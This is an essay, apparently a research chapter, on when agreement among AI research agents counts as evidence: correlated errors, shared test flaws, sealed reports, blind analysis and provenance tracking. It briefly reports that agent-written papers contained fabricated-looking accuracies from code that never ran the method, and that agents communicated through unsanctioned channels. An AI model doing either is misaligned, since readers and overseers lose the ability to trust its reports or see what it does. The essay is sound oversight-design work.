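In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) calculated how such correlations affect a majority vote. They had 28 models accept or reject factual claims, programs, solutions to mathematics problems and answers to trick questions. Their correlations refer to an assumed score behind each vote, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Repeated runs of one model were nearly identical, and open models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. By their formula, if each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee will be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model.

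### From test questions to research findings

All these figures come from short questions with known answers. A research agent makes dozens of choices before it reaches a conclusion, which leaves more room for copies to diverge. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported it. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about the market for a large share fund and disagreed about as much as human teams had. Much of the disagreement was between different models, each of which tended to use particular measures, so agents running the same model agreed more than the overall spread suggests.

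Agents also seem to cluster more than people do. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared agents' and humans' analyses of whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. 86% of the agents' analyses and 76% of the 29 human analyses concluded that they do. The agents' conclusions formed two tight groups, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly.

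Variety of this kind doesn't make the agents' errors independent. The agents in each of these studies all used one dataset, so they are in the same position as Dietrich and List's jurors. If the sample is unrepresentative, a hundred different methods may all lead to the wrong answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the same problem in a group of three models that looked up evidence to settle prediction markets. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

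A correlation is also an average over many questions, but a reader usually has to judge one finding. An average of 0.5 could mean that the models share some errors on every question, or that they fail together on half of the questions and separately on the rest. Hossain and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to very different models or tasks.

The general pattern probably carries over. Errors are positively correlated in every study here, and using models from different companies reduces the correlation without removing it. But the 0.56 figure comes from a study of judges, so it shouldn't be applied to a claim about sycophancy. It is better to estimate the probability that something the agents share would have produced this particular finding even if the finding were false.

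### A flaw that all the agents might share

Suppose, as in the example with five agents, that an agent reports a finding with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Now add a 5% chance that the agents' common test has a flaw that makes every agent report the finding regardless of the truth. If f is the chance of a flaw, n unanimous reports have the likelihood ratio

(f + (1 − f) × 0.6ⁿ) / (f + (1 − f) × 0.2ⁿ)

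For two agents this is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.36) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.392 / 0.088, or about 4.5. The last column of the table gives the chance that the finding is true, starting from a prior of 10%.

| Unanimous agents | Ratio without a flaw | Ratio with a 5% chance of a flaw | Chance that the finding is true, allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 27 | 4.4 | 33% |
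| 4 | 81 | 3.4 | 27% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.1 | 11% |

A second agent's agreement strengthens the case, a third's adds nothing, and each one after that weakens it. Ten agents with a sound test would all report a true finding only 0.6% of the time, while a flaw would make all ten report it every time. If all ten agree, the cause is therefore nearly nine times as likely to be a flaw as a sound test of a true finding, even though the prior probability of a flaw was only 5%.

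The effective number greatly overstates the evidence here. When the finding is false, the possible flaw gives the agents' reports a correlation of only one sixth, so ten agents have an effective number of four. Four independent reports, each with the single-agent ratio of 2.6, would have a combined ratio of about 45, but the true ratio for the ten agents is 1.1.

Unanimity is less suspicious when the agents are more reliable. If each agent reported a true finding 95% of the time instead of 60%, ten unanimous reports would have a ratio of about 12, because agents using a sound test would often be unanimous too. But however reliable the agents are, the ratio can't exceed 1/f, which is 20 when the chance of a flaw is 5%. At that limit, a reader who starts out 10% confident in the finding can't get above 69% by adding agents that use the same test. Getting higher requires showing that the test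 is sound or using a different one.

### When unanimous evidence is suspicious

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect using a Roman pot found in Britain. Before testing, the pot is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, but the laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element during manufacture, and such a pot tests positive 90% of the time wherever it was made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results, then falls back towards 50% with further positives, because a pot from one of those workshops is a better explanation for a long run of positives than ordinary British clay.

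Their second example concerns identity parades. They estimated from experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the police arrange the parade badly, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Even if this happens in only one parade in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If it happens in one in a hundred, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

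Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, judged ordinary capital cases with 23 members, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free.

A dissenting agent can thus make a finding more believable. Suppose four agents use the test in the table, and three report the finding and one doesn't. The flaw would have made all four report it, so the one agent that didn't report it rules the flaw out. The likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 13.5, compared with 3.4 when all four agree. The effect is smaller if a flawed test produces a report only 90% of the time, as in the example of the pot. The ratio is then 8.8 with one dissenter and 4.5 with none.

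Dietrich and List's model doesn't have this reversal. Its jurors are as likely to be unanimous when the evidence is misleading as when it is sound, so a long run of matching votes doesn't make misleading evidence more probable. Confidence rises to its limit and stays there. It falls only if the fault makes agreement more likely than the truth does. Li and Hai reach a similar conclusion for committees that approve or reject proposals. Unanimous approval can be a weaker sign of quality when members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. A shared scoring bug has this effect because it makes the agents more uniform when they are wrong.

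### Ten agreeing reports

Suppose ten agents report that a filter on the training data reduces sycophancy, and a reader had given that finding a 10% chance of being true. If the reader treats the reports as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and the chance rises to 99.98%.

The record shows that the reports are not alike:

- Six agents reported after reading the others' results, and nothing shows that they did any work of their own.
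- Three agents sealed their reports, meaning that they fixed them before they could see anyone else's, but all three used the same model and the same test.
- One agent sealed its report and used another model and another test.

The six late reports get no weight, because an agent that simply follows the others would report the finding whether or not it is true. The three sealed reports have a combined ratio of 4.4, the table's value for three agents with a possible shared flaw. The report from the agent with its own model and test has a ratio of 3. Multiplying these gives about 13.3, which raises the odds from 1:9 to about 1.5:1, so the chance that the finding is true is about 60%.

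Most of the inputs are guesses, so the reader should change them one at a time and see what happens.

| Change | Chance that the finding is true |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The chance of a flaw in the shared test is 1% | 81% |
| The chance of a flaw in the shared test is 20% | 38% |
| The other test also has a 5% chance of a flaw, unrelated to the first | 56% |
| One possible flaw affects both tests | 27% |
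| Before the reports, the finding had a 1% chance of being true | 12% |
| Before the reports, the finding had a 50% chance of being true | 93% |
| An eleventh agent, sealed and with a third test, found nothing | 42% |

The two tests might have different names but draw their questions from the same collection, or use the same model to score the answers. If so, a single flaw could produce all four sealed reports, and the reader should believe the finding less than half as strongly as if the tests were separate. Checking for this overlap may take only an hour and is more useful than several further reports.

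The calculation also assumes that only these ten agents tried the filter. Any others that tried it without reporting it would lower the answer, as the eleventh agent does in the table.

Giving the six late agents no weight may be too strict if some of them ran their own experiments. Suppose such an agent, already expecting the result, reports the finding with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If two of the six ran separate, sound tests and reported the finding, the chance that it is true rises from 60% to 72%.

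If those two agents ran the shared test instead, the chance falls to 53%, because their results make a flaw in that test more likely and this outweighs the little support they add. The same difference should guide the choice of the next experiment, since one more sealed report in favour of the finding would raise the chance to 82% if it came from a third, sound test, but lower it to 53% if it came from the shared one.

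### Networks for larger bodies of evidence

A reader can do this calculation by hand for ten reports and one or two possible flaws. For dozens of papers that share models, datasets and assumptions in different combinations, a Bayesian network is easier. Dietrich and List used one for their juries. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain facts and whose arrows run from causes to effects. The reader writes down how probable each node is given the nodes that point to it, and a program calculates how each observation changes the probabilities of the other nodes.

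In the example above, the truth of the filter finding would be one node, with arrows to the four sealed reports. A possible flaw in the shared test would be another node, with arrows to the three reports that relied on it. Each late report would have arrows from the reports its author had read. Without the diagram, describing every combination of ten yes-or-no reports would take 1,023 probabilities if the finding is true and another 1,023 if it is false. The diagram reduces this to a few dozen at most, many of them equal.

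A network would also suit the hypothetical safety assessment in which ten papers relied on the persona selection model. That assumption would be a node with arrows to all ten papers. If a new experiment cast doubt on it, the program would reduce the support for all ten results, and nobody would have to remember which papers had relied on it.

The program can only account for arrows that somebody has drawn. If two agents use different datasets that, unknown to anyone, sample the same population, the network will treat their results as independent. Bara points out that even a complete history of each report's origins cannot rule out such a hidden common cause. A sensible precaution is to add a node for an unknown flaw that affects every report, give it a small probability, and see how much the answer changes. In the ten-report example, a 2% chance of a flaw behind all four sealed reports, on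 top of the 5% chance for the shared test, lowers the answer from 60% to about 38%.

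## Organising research so that agreement counts as evidence

Whoever runs the agents can arrange the work beforehand so that fewer reports have to be discounted for what the agents had in common, while a reader who receives ten reports can only discount them afterwards.

### Isolate, seal, release, build, confirm

The arrangement has five steps:

1. Isolate a first group of agents. They all get the same question, but none of them can see another's work.
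2. Have each agent seal its report before it sees anyone else's. The report gives the conclusion, the size of the effect, the agent's confidence and every experiment it ran, including the failures. An agent that found nothing seals a report too.
3. Release all the reports together.
4. Let the other agents read the reports and build on them.
5. Confirm any finding that matters with a new group that has not seen the reports and that uses a different model, method, data and test.

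Releasing all the reports at once matters because agents finish at different times. If each report went out as soon as it was ready, slower agents would read the earlier reports before finishing their own, and a cascade could begin. The early reports would also be biased towards apparent successes, since an agent whose first experiment seems to succeed has less reason to keep working.

Suppose each agent's experiment gives the right answer 70% of the time. The majority of five isolated agents is wrong 16% of the time. This falls to 10% with nine agents and 5% with fifteen. The chain of agents in the cascade model is wrong about 25% of the time.

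These figures assume that the agents make errors independently. If there were a 5% chance of a flaw that misleads all of them, the error rate of fifteen agents would roughly double, to about 10%. Isolating the agents does not reduce this risk, so the fifth step is needed.

### How many agents to isolate

Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied a cascade model in which a planner makes some people decide at the start, without seeing anyone else's choice. These "guinea pigs" can't learn from others, but everyone after them can learn from several separate pieces of evidence instead of one or two. Fiore and Morone (2008), in *A Simple Note on Informational Cascades*, summarise his finding that having one guinea pig decide alongside the first person is better for the group as a whole than having none, but isolating everybody is worse than isolating nobody, so the best number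 lies in between.

Fiore and Morone calculated the benefit of isolating the first people to decide in a line of 100 whose private signals are right 75% of the time. The line ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time without isolation, 94% if the first six people decide alone, and 97% if the first ten do.

Fiore and Morone also tested this with students, who decided in groups of ten whether to invest in an imaginary product. The students were right 79% of the time when the first four had to decide alone, and 64% of the time when everyone could see the earlier choices. Part of this gap was luck, because the first student's private hint was right in only 18 of 40 rounds in the unrestricted groups, while the hints to the four isolated students were right 80% of the time. Fiore and Morone adjusted the earnings at each position for the hints received there, but a bad hint to the first student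 also misleads the students who decide later, so I would put more weight on the calculation than on the experiment.

The best number of agents to isolate grows much more slowly than the team. The table's figures hold if experiments are right 70% of the time and every later agent adopts the majority view of the isolated group.

| Agents in the team | Best number to isolate | Share of all agents that report the wrong answer |
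|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 19% |
| 100 | 19 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 43 | 1.6% |

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, studied a version in which the people who ignore others are spread along the line. They proved that it is best for the person at position t to ignore others with probability c/t, where c depends on the quality of the signals. For signals that are right 70% of the time, c is about 24. The first 24 agents would all work alone, then about one in eight around position 200 and one in forty around position 1,000. An agent that works alone contradicts a wrong cascade 70% of the time but a right one only 30% of the time, so objections accumulate faster when the team is wrong. In the long run, the chance that the agent at position t is wrong falls to about 7/t.

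A long project can copy this by occasionally starting an agent that cannot read the forum and sealing its report. The organiser should label these reports as isolated. The agents in the model have no such labels, so they must guess which agents were following the others.

Sgroi's optimal number of isolated people may be too low for research. His planner counts the isolated people's own mistakes as losses, because they have to live with their choices. A wrong report from an isolated research agent does little harm if a reader weighs it with the other reports. For a question such as whether a model is safe to release, the main reason to limit the number of isolated agents is cost.

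### What isolation costs

Isolated agents repeat one another's work. Wen and colleagues' nine agents cost about $18,000 over five days. If all nine had spent the first day in isolation and eight had only repeated the ninth's work, the repetition would have wasted about $4,200, nearly a quarter of the budget.

Isolated agents also cannot build on one another's successes. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a server on which teams of AI agents, called laboratories, could publish papers and read earlier ones. The laboratories looked for prompting techniques that would help a small model, GPT-4o mini, solve 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 70.2% without help. A laboratory that could read its earlier papers raised this to 78.2% over 40 papers. Without access to its earlier papers, a laboratory nearly stopped making progress after about ten papers, at 73–74%.

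That comparison mostly measures the value of memory, because the laboratory without access could not read even its own earlier papers. Schmidgall and Moor tested the effect of contact between researchers more directly in another experiment. Three laboratories that read one another's papers reached 78.7% on average, compared with 77.4% in three further runs in which a laboratory worked alone. The 1.3-point difference is small, especially since the laboratories picked their best techniques using the same 500 problems on which they reported their scores.

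Sharing papers sped up the research more than it improved accuracy. The three connected laboratories reached 76.2% accuracy after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But running three laboratories cost $280, compared with $92 for one, and they sometimes duplicated one another's experiments even though they could share papers.

The method of sharing matters too. Wen and colleagues tried three while developing their system: a database of findings that agents searched by keyword, a remote search tool that could handle more complex requests, and a full copy of all findings in every agent's own workspace. The full copies worked best, because an agent that browses can come across a result it would not have known to search for. With the remote tool, agents still typed in little more than keywords. This evidence comes from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not compare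 any of the methods with no sharing.

When every agent has a full local copy of everything, it is hard to tell afterwards who influenced whom. A search tool at least leaves a list of queries. Delayed sharing avoids much of the conflict between giving agents full access and tracing influence, because agents can seal their first reports in isolation and then receive full copies.

### Whether less communication makes a team more reliable

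In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that a scientific community can be more reliable if its members hear less about one another's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with an example about doctors. An old drug works 50% of the time and a new one 50.1%, but the doctors know only that the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she prefers, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

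Only patients on the new drug provide useful information, because everyone already knows how well the old one works. If all the doctors give up on the new drug, they will never discover their mistake. This can easily happen, because 1,000 patients on the new drug will produce fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. When every doctor sees every result, a few unlucky batches can lead them all to abandon the new drug at once. If the doctors instead form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, some will probably not see the bad results and will keep using the new drug, and their later results can lead the others to return to it.

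Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the ring's advantage soon disappears. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, the ring found the better drug less than two percentage points more often than a fully connected group. At 52.5% there was no difference, since results from a batch of 1,000 patients then point to the wrong drug only about 5% of the time. More doctors also reduced the advantage. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% drug, the ring always reached the right answer and the connected group did so 99.1% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

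So less communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and hardly any difference between the options. Some teams of AI agents fit this description, for example five agents comparing training methods whose scores differ by less than the noise. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better solutions than withholding data, such as testing both options for longer or agreeing on how much data to collect before dropping one. This should be easier with agents than with people. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, points out that people may explore too little, because a person who explores an option that looks inferior is worse off for it while the whole group benefits. An organiser can assign an agent to explore that option.

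Studies of other problems have produced conflicting results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) recounts that simulations by Lazer and Friedman favoured sparse networks on complex problems, but that better-connected groups did better when Mason and Watts tested this with people. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that groups of language models did best with moderately sparse links.

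*The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated and connected agents. Teams of five agents, all running a small Qwen model, tried to solve 100 problems, each of which asked for the formula behind a set of numbers. Each agent made ten attempts at each problem. In one arrangement the agents saw nobody else's proposals, in another each read one colleague's latest proposal, forming a ring, and in a third everyone read everyone's. Shi and colleagues then took the formula that best fitted the data the agents had seen and measured its error on new data.

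On average, the ring's error was about twice that of the isolated team. The fully connected team did about as well as the isolated one, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference either way. The isolated agents tried more kinds of formula, a median of 8.5 per problem, compared with 7 for the fully connected team and 2 for the ring. On most problems the errors hardly differed, so a minority of large failures must account for most of the ring's higher average error.

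The ranking of the teams also depended on how Shi and colleagues chose the final answer. When they took the most common formula in the last round, the fully connected team's average error was about six times that of the isolated team. The connected agents had found good formulas but did not always settle on them. A team whose agents communicate should therefore choose its answer by testing all its proposals rather than by counting votes at the end.

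Zollman, like Shi and colleagues, asks which arrangement leads a team to the right answer, which is a separate question from how strong the team's agreement is as evidence. In a ring, every result can eventually influence everyone, so the members' agreement may still rest on a few early experiments. Reducing the number of links slows contagion but does not replace sealed reports.

### What the confirming group should change

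A second group of agents adds little if it would repeat the first group's mistakes. The philosopher William Wimsatt discussed this problem in his 1981 essay *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. He argued that scientists are right to trust a result more when several independent methods lead to it, but warned that this robustness can be an illusion.

One of his examples is group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Biologists had built mathematical models that made it look too weak to matter. In 1978 Michael Wade pointed out that these models, though they differed in many ways, shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection. Many, for instance, mixed migrants from all the groups in a single pool before forming new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups that selection could act on.

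Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) helps researchers choose what to change in a new test. On his account, the test adds support if it can rule out a specific rival explanation of the earlier results. The botanist Robert Brown did this in 1827. He saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected at first that they moved because they were alive. Testing more kinds of fresh pollen could not have ruled that out. Brown tried plants that had been dead for years and then ground-up minerals, and found that their particles jiggled too.

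Suppose a first group of agents reports that a filter on the training data reduces sycophancy. After reading the reports, someone thinks there is a 67% chance that the filter works and a 33% chance that it only shortens the model's answers, which the test happens to reward. If new agents with a different model use the same test, they will probably see an improvement in either case, so a positive result leaves the chance that the filter works at 67%. Suppose instead that they compare only answers of equal length, and this test shows an improvement 90% of the time if the filter works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result then raises the chance to 95%.

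The table lists other rival explanations and a test for each.

| Possible reason why the agents agree | Test |
|---|---|
| The scoring script has a bug | Have someone write a new script without seeing the old one |
| The data set is unusual | Collect new data from another source |
| The prompt hinted that the filter works | Ask new agents about several filters, some of them useless |
| Agents running this model expect filters to work | Hide which results come from the filtered data |

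Changing everything at once is usually best in the first confirming group, because a finding that survives has passed all these tests together. If the finding disappears, the organiser won't know which change was responsible, but can find out by bringing back the original elements one at a time.

### What physicists do about expected answers

Physicists have had to deal with researchers who know what answer to expect. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements of the speed of light and gave a value of 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second. Several measurements from the preceding years agreed closely with that value. The correct value is about 299,792, so the consensus was wrong by four times its stated error.

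Richard Feynman described a similar case in a 1974 speech about the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's measurement was slightly too low because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements rose only gradually to the correct value because physicists looked for a mistake when a result was much higher than Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close to his. This can happen without anyone cheating, but it is difficult to prove in any one case because measurements can also cluster around a wrong value when they share a fault in the equipment or a wrong constant.

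Blind analysis prevents physicists from steering towards the expected answer. When Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in the 1930s, he needed to know one angle in his apparatus to calculate the result. He asked his machinist to make the angle only approximately what the design required, and did not measure it precisely until he had finished everything else. Many physicists now have a computer add a secret number to their result, and remove it only after they have settled the analysis.

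The same method would work for AI agents. A program could randomly assign the labels P and Q to the scores from the filtered and unfiltered data. The agent would decide which answers to exclude and which statistics to use, seal those decisions, and only then learn which label marked the filtered data. It could still try ten analyses before sealing its decisions, but it would not know which ones made the filter look good.

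The blinding fails if the agent can work out the labels, perhaps because the filtered model's answers are noticeably blunter. The organiser can check by asking each agent to guess the labels before revealing them. If 18 out of 20 agents guess correctly, the blinding failed. Blinding also cannot correct a fault in the test itself, such as the wrong value Millikan used for the viscosity of air.

Separate experiments can catch some of these faults. The Large Hadron Collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which differ in design and are run by separate collaborations that analyse their own data. In July 2012 both collaborations announced a new particle, the Higgs boson, and their measurements of its mass nearly matched. Two detectors of different design were unlikely to have the same hardware fault, so this agreement was much better evidence than agreement between two analyses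 of one detector's data would have been. The experiments did share the collider, much of the theory and some simulation software.

Their agreement has also been misleading. In December 2015 both collaborations reported more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. Neither claimed a discovery, but theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what new particle might have caused the excess. By August 2016 the detectors had collected several times as much data and the excess had disappeared. The new data, rather than a reanalysis of the old data, showed that it had been a chance fluctuation in both experiments. Physicists search at many energies, so some small excesses are bound to appear by chance, and a few will appear at the same energy in both experiments.

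### Choosing an arrangement and noticing when it fails

The table compares isolation until the end of a project, delayed sharing as in the five steps, and open sharing from the start.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | What agreement allows a reader to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Highest, because every agent repeats the basic work | Slowest | The agents did not influence one another, but may share a flaw |
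| Delayed sharing | Some repeated work before the release | Slow at first, then about as fast as open sharing | The same for sealed reports; later reports count only for new experiments |
| Open sharing | Lowest | Usually fastest | The team accepts the finding; its support depends on how many separate experiments lie behind it |

Open sharing is sensible for finding promising methods and for problems where a computer can check the answer. Full isolation is worth the drawbacks for a narrow question with serious consequences. For most other research I would choose delayed sharing, because much of the benefit of isolation comes from the first few sealed reports.

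An organiser can also begin with open sharing and, once the team has found something worth testing, give the test to new agents isolated from the team. The new agents need to know the question, but "Does this filter reduce sycophancy?" suggests that someone thinks it does. Listing the filter with several useless ones makes the hint much weaker.

Full isolation fails when information gets through, as it did for the agents that wrote to a German wiki. To detect this, the organiser can post a harmless made-up detail on the connected team's forum, such as a random code name for a common technique. If the code name turns up in an isolated agent's report, there is a leak. A leak can also go undetected, because an agent may read the post without repeating the name. Isolated agents can also drift into answering different questions. The organiser can tell this has happened when their reports can't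 be compared on the points fixed beforehand.

Delayed sharing often fails because reports are vague or missing. A vague report can match almost any other, and if twelve agents started but only nine reports arrived, the other three agents may have found nothing. A leaderboard that stays visible during the isolated phase also lets every agent see which methods score well.

People may also forget the sealed reports after the release. Suppose six of nine agents report that a method works and three that it fails. If each is right 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio in the method's favour is (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 13. The three dissenters then read the other reports and change their minds, so all nine now say the method works. Nine independent reports that the method works would give a ratio of about 2,000, but if the dissenters ran no new experiments, the ratio is still about 13. The organiser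 should therefore publish the original count alongside any later consensus, and ask every agent that changes its conclusion which new result persuaded it.

Open sharing fails when the team builds on an early result that nobody has checked. Some papers by Schmidgall and Moor's agents contained results that did not match the experiments, and in some cases the program had printed realistic-looking accuracies without running the method. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any score, but other agents can read a paper on a shared server as soon as it appears. The warning signs are a sudden drop in the variety of methods after the first high score, and a growing number of reports that all lead back to one run. An organiser who sees them can have an isolated agent repeat that run from a written description, without the original code or the reported result.

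## Recording where each finding came from

An organiser who isolates agents and seals their reports still needs a provenance record to show other people that the isolation held. The record has to cover what the agents read during the project, what they had in common before it started, and what earlier models passed to them in training, because any of these can lead them to agree.

### What each agent read

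The best place to record what an agent reads is the software that runs it, because a language model can use only the text that this software puts into its context, the material it receives before it writes anything. If the software saves everything that enters the context, with a timestamp, the log will cover forum posts, web pages, teammates' files and the organiser's instructions.

The log should record everything the agent saw, including search results it didn't open. A title like "Filtering cuts sycophancy by a third" reveals the finding by itself, and a leaderboard or memory file can also reveal one. If an agent reads a survey by a "librarian" agent, the log should link to the papers the survey draws on, because the agent has learned about them indirectly.

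Such a log can be kept to a reasonable size by saving only what each model call adds to the context, since almost all of each context repeats the one before. For an agent that calls its model 2,000 times a day with 100,000 tokens of context, saving every context in full would take 200 million tokens a day. If each call adds 500 new tokens, saving only those takes one million.

The log belongs outside the agents' workspaces, as in Wen and colleagues' setup. The sharing method that worked best for them gave every agent a full copy of all findings, so a record of delivery shows only what an agent could have read. Logging the context also deals with this problem, because it records which findings the agent read.

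If a complete log contains no trace of A's finding before B reports it, B did not read the finding during the project. If the log does contain an earlier trace, B may have read the finding without being influenced by it. *PROV DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for provenance records, gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painter has used the paint but the picture does not derive from it.

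An investigator can test whether a post influenced an agent by restarting the agent from a saved point, with and without the post. If nine of ten restarts reach the finding with the post and four of ten reach it without, the post probably made a difference, though the agent might well have reached the finding anyway. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, explains that this kind of dependence always has to be inferred from such tests, because a log cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

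A read log also misses what influenced the people. It will contain the instruction "look at filtering", but not the conversation in which the organiser heard that filtering works. The organiser should therefore write down where each suggested direction came from. Clark reports that agents have sometimes communicated through channels nobody had provided, so a log of the official channels may be incomplete.

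### Proving when a finding existed

In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a jumble of 37 letters. In the right order, they formed a Latin sentence announcing that he had observed the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple. Robert Hooke did the same in 1676 with his law of springs, which he published as "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). Both men could claim priority from the date of the anagram without telling their rivals what they had found.

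Anagrams work badly for this because the same letters can fit several claims, so a dishonest author can wait and choose the one that turns out to be right. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters of one of Galileo's anagrams into a greeting, in slightly strained Latin, to two moons of Mars, which nobody saw until 1877. Short anagrams are also easy to solve. Hooke's 14 letters have about 1.2 billion arrangements, which a modern computer can run through quickly.

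A cryptographic hash avoids both problems. It is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. The common version, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

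An agent that wants to seal a report publishes the hash on the day it finishes and the report itself later. Anyone can then hash the report and check that the two strings match. Three precautions are necessary:

- The hash must go somewhere the author cannot backdate it, such as a public log that other people copy.
- The report should include a long random string. Without one, a rival could guess a short report. If the finding must name one of 100 filters, a direction and one of 1,000 effect sizes, there are only 200,000 possible reports to hash and compare.
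- Each agent should publish one hash per question and later reveal the report behind it, whatever the result. Otherwise an agent facing ten yes-or-no questions could seal all 1,024 possible sets of answers and reveal only the correct one.

The hash proves that the report existed by a certain time, but not that the agent reached the finding independently, because an agent can read a teammate's finding at noon and publish a hash at one o'clock. If two agents both publish hashes before either report comes out, neither can have copied the other's published report, but a draft or a hint could still have passed between them, so the read logs are still necessary. A hash also doesn't show that the finding is true. Galileo mistakenly reported that Saturn was triple because his telescope was too weak to show its rings clearly.

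### What the agents had in common

Shared ancestry leaves no trace in a log of messages, so the organiser has to record what each agent started with.

| What to record | What a match reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Both agents run the same model | Two models with different names share a base |
| The full prompt | Both agents received the same hint | The same hint in different words |
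| Versions of tools and code | Both agents relied on the same library | Two libraries that contain the same borrowed code |
| A hash of each data set | One file has two names | Two files that mostly overlap |
| A hash of each test, and the model that scores it | Both agents used the same test or judge | Two tests that reward the same irrelevant feature |

Hashes identify only exact copies, so the organiser should also count how many examples two data sets share.

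The model's ancestry is often the hardest item to establish. *TokenPrint* (2026) notes that developers of openly available models may not name the model they started from and often disclose their training data incompletely, and that supposedly independent models may share much of that data. A model can also have several ancestors, because developers sometimes merge models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests for a set of ancestors instead of picking the most likely one.

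Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that compares two models' weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Which unit takes on which role depends on the model's random starting weights. Two models with different starting weights should therefore have their units in unrelated orders, while a model adapted from another keeps the original order.

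The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs occupy the same positions. With ten units, every pair would match in position by chance only once in 3.6 million cases if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, and it identified all 69 related pairs. It also confirmed that a leaked model from the company Mistral derived from Llama 2.

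Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that still works after this shuffling and between models with different architectures, but it doesn't have an exact error rate like the first test.

Both tests need the weights, which companies rarely publish for their best models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers and the order of the original model's training examples. Training leaves stronger traces of recent examples than of early ones. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model's answers would correlate with that order only by chance, so a strong correlation is evidence that the suspect model descends from the original. In tests on more than 40 adapted models, the probability of so strong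 a correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. Another version takes more compute, because it repeats the end of the original training with the data reshuffled, but it can work from a few hundred tokens of text.

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Either kind of shared ancestry can lead two agents to the same false finding. The test therefore gives good reason to discount an agreement between "related" models but poor reason to trust one between "independent" models. Descent is also an unreliable guide to behaviour, since Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

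### From one generation of models to the next

Findings can also reach an agent through training, before its project begins. New models learn from papers and web pages that older models wrote. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that models now also write training examples, filter training text, label which answers are better and judge outputs.

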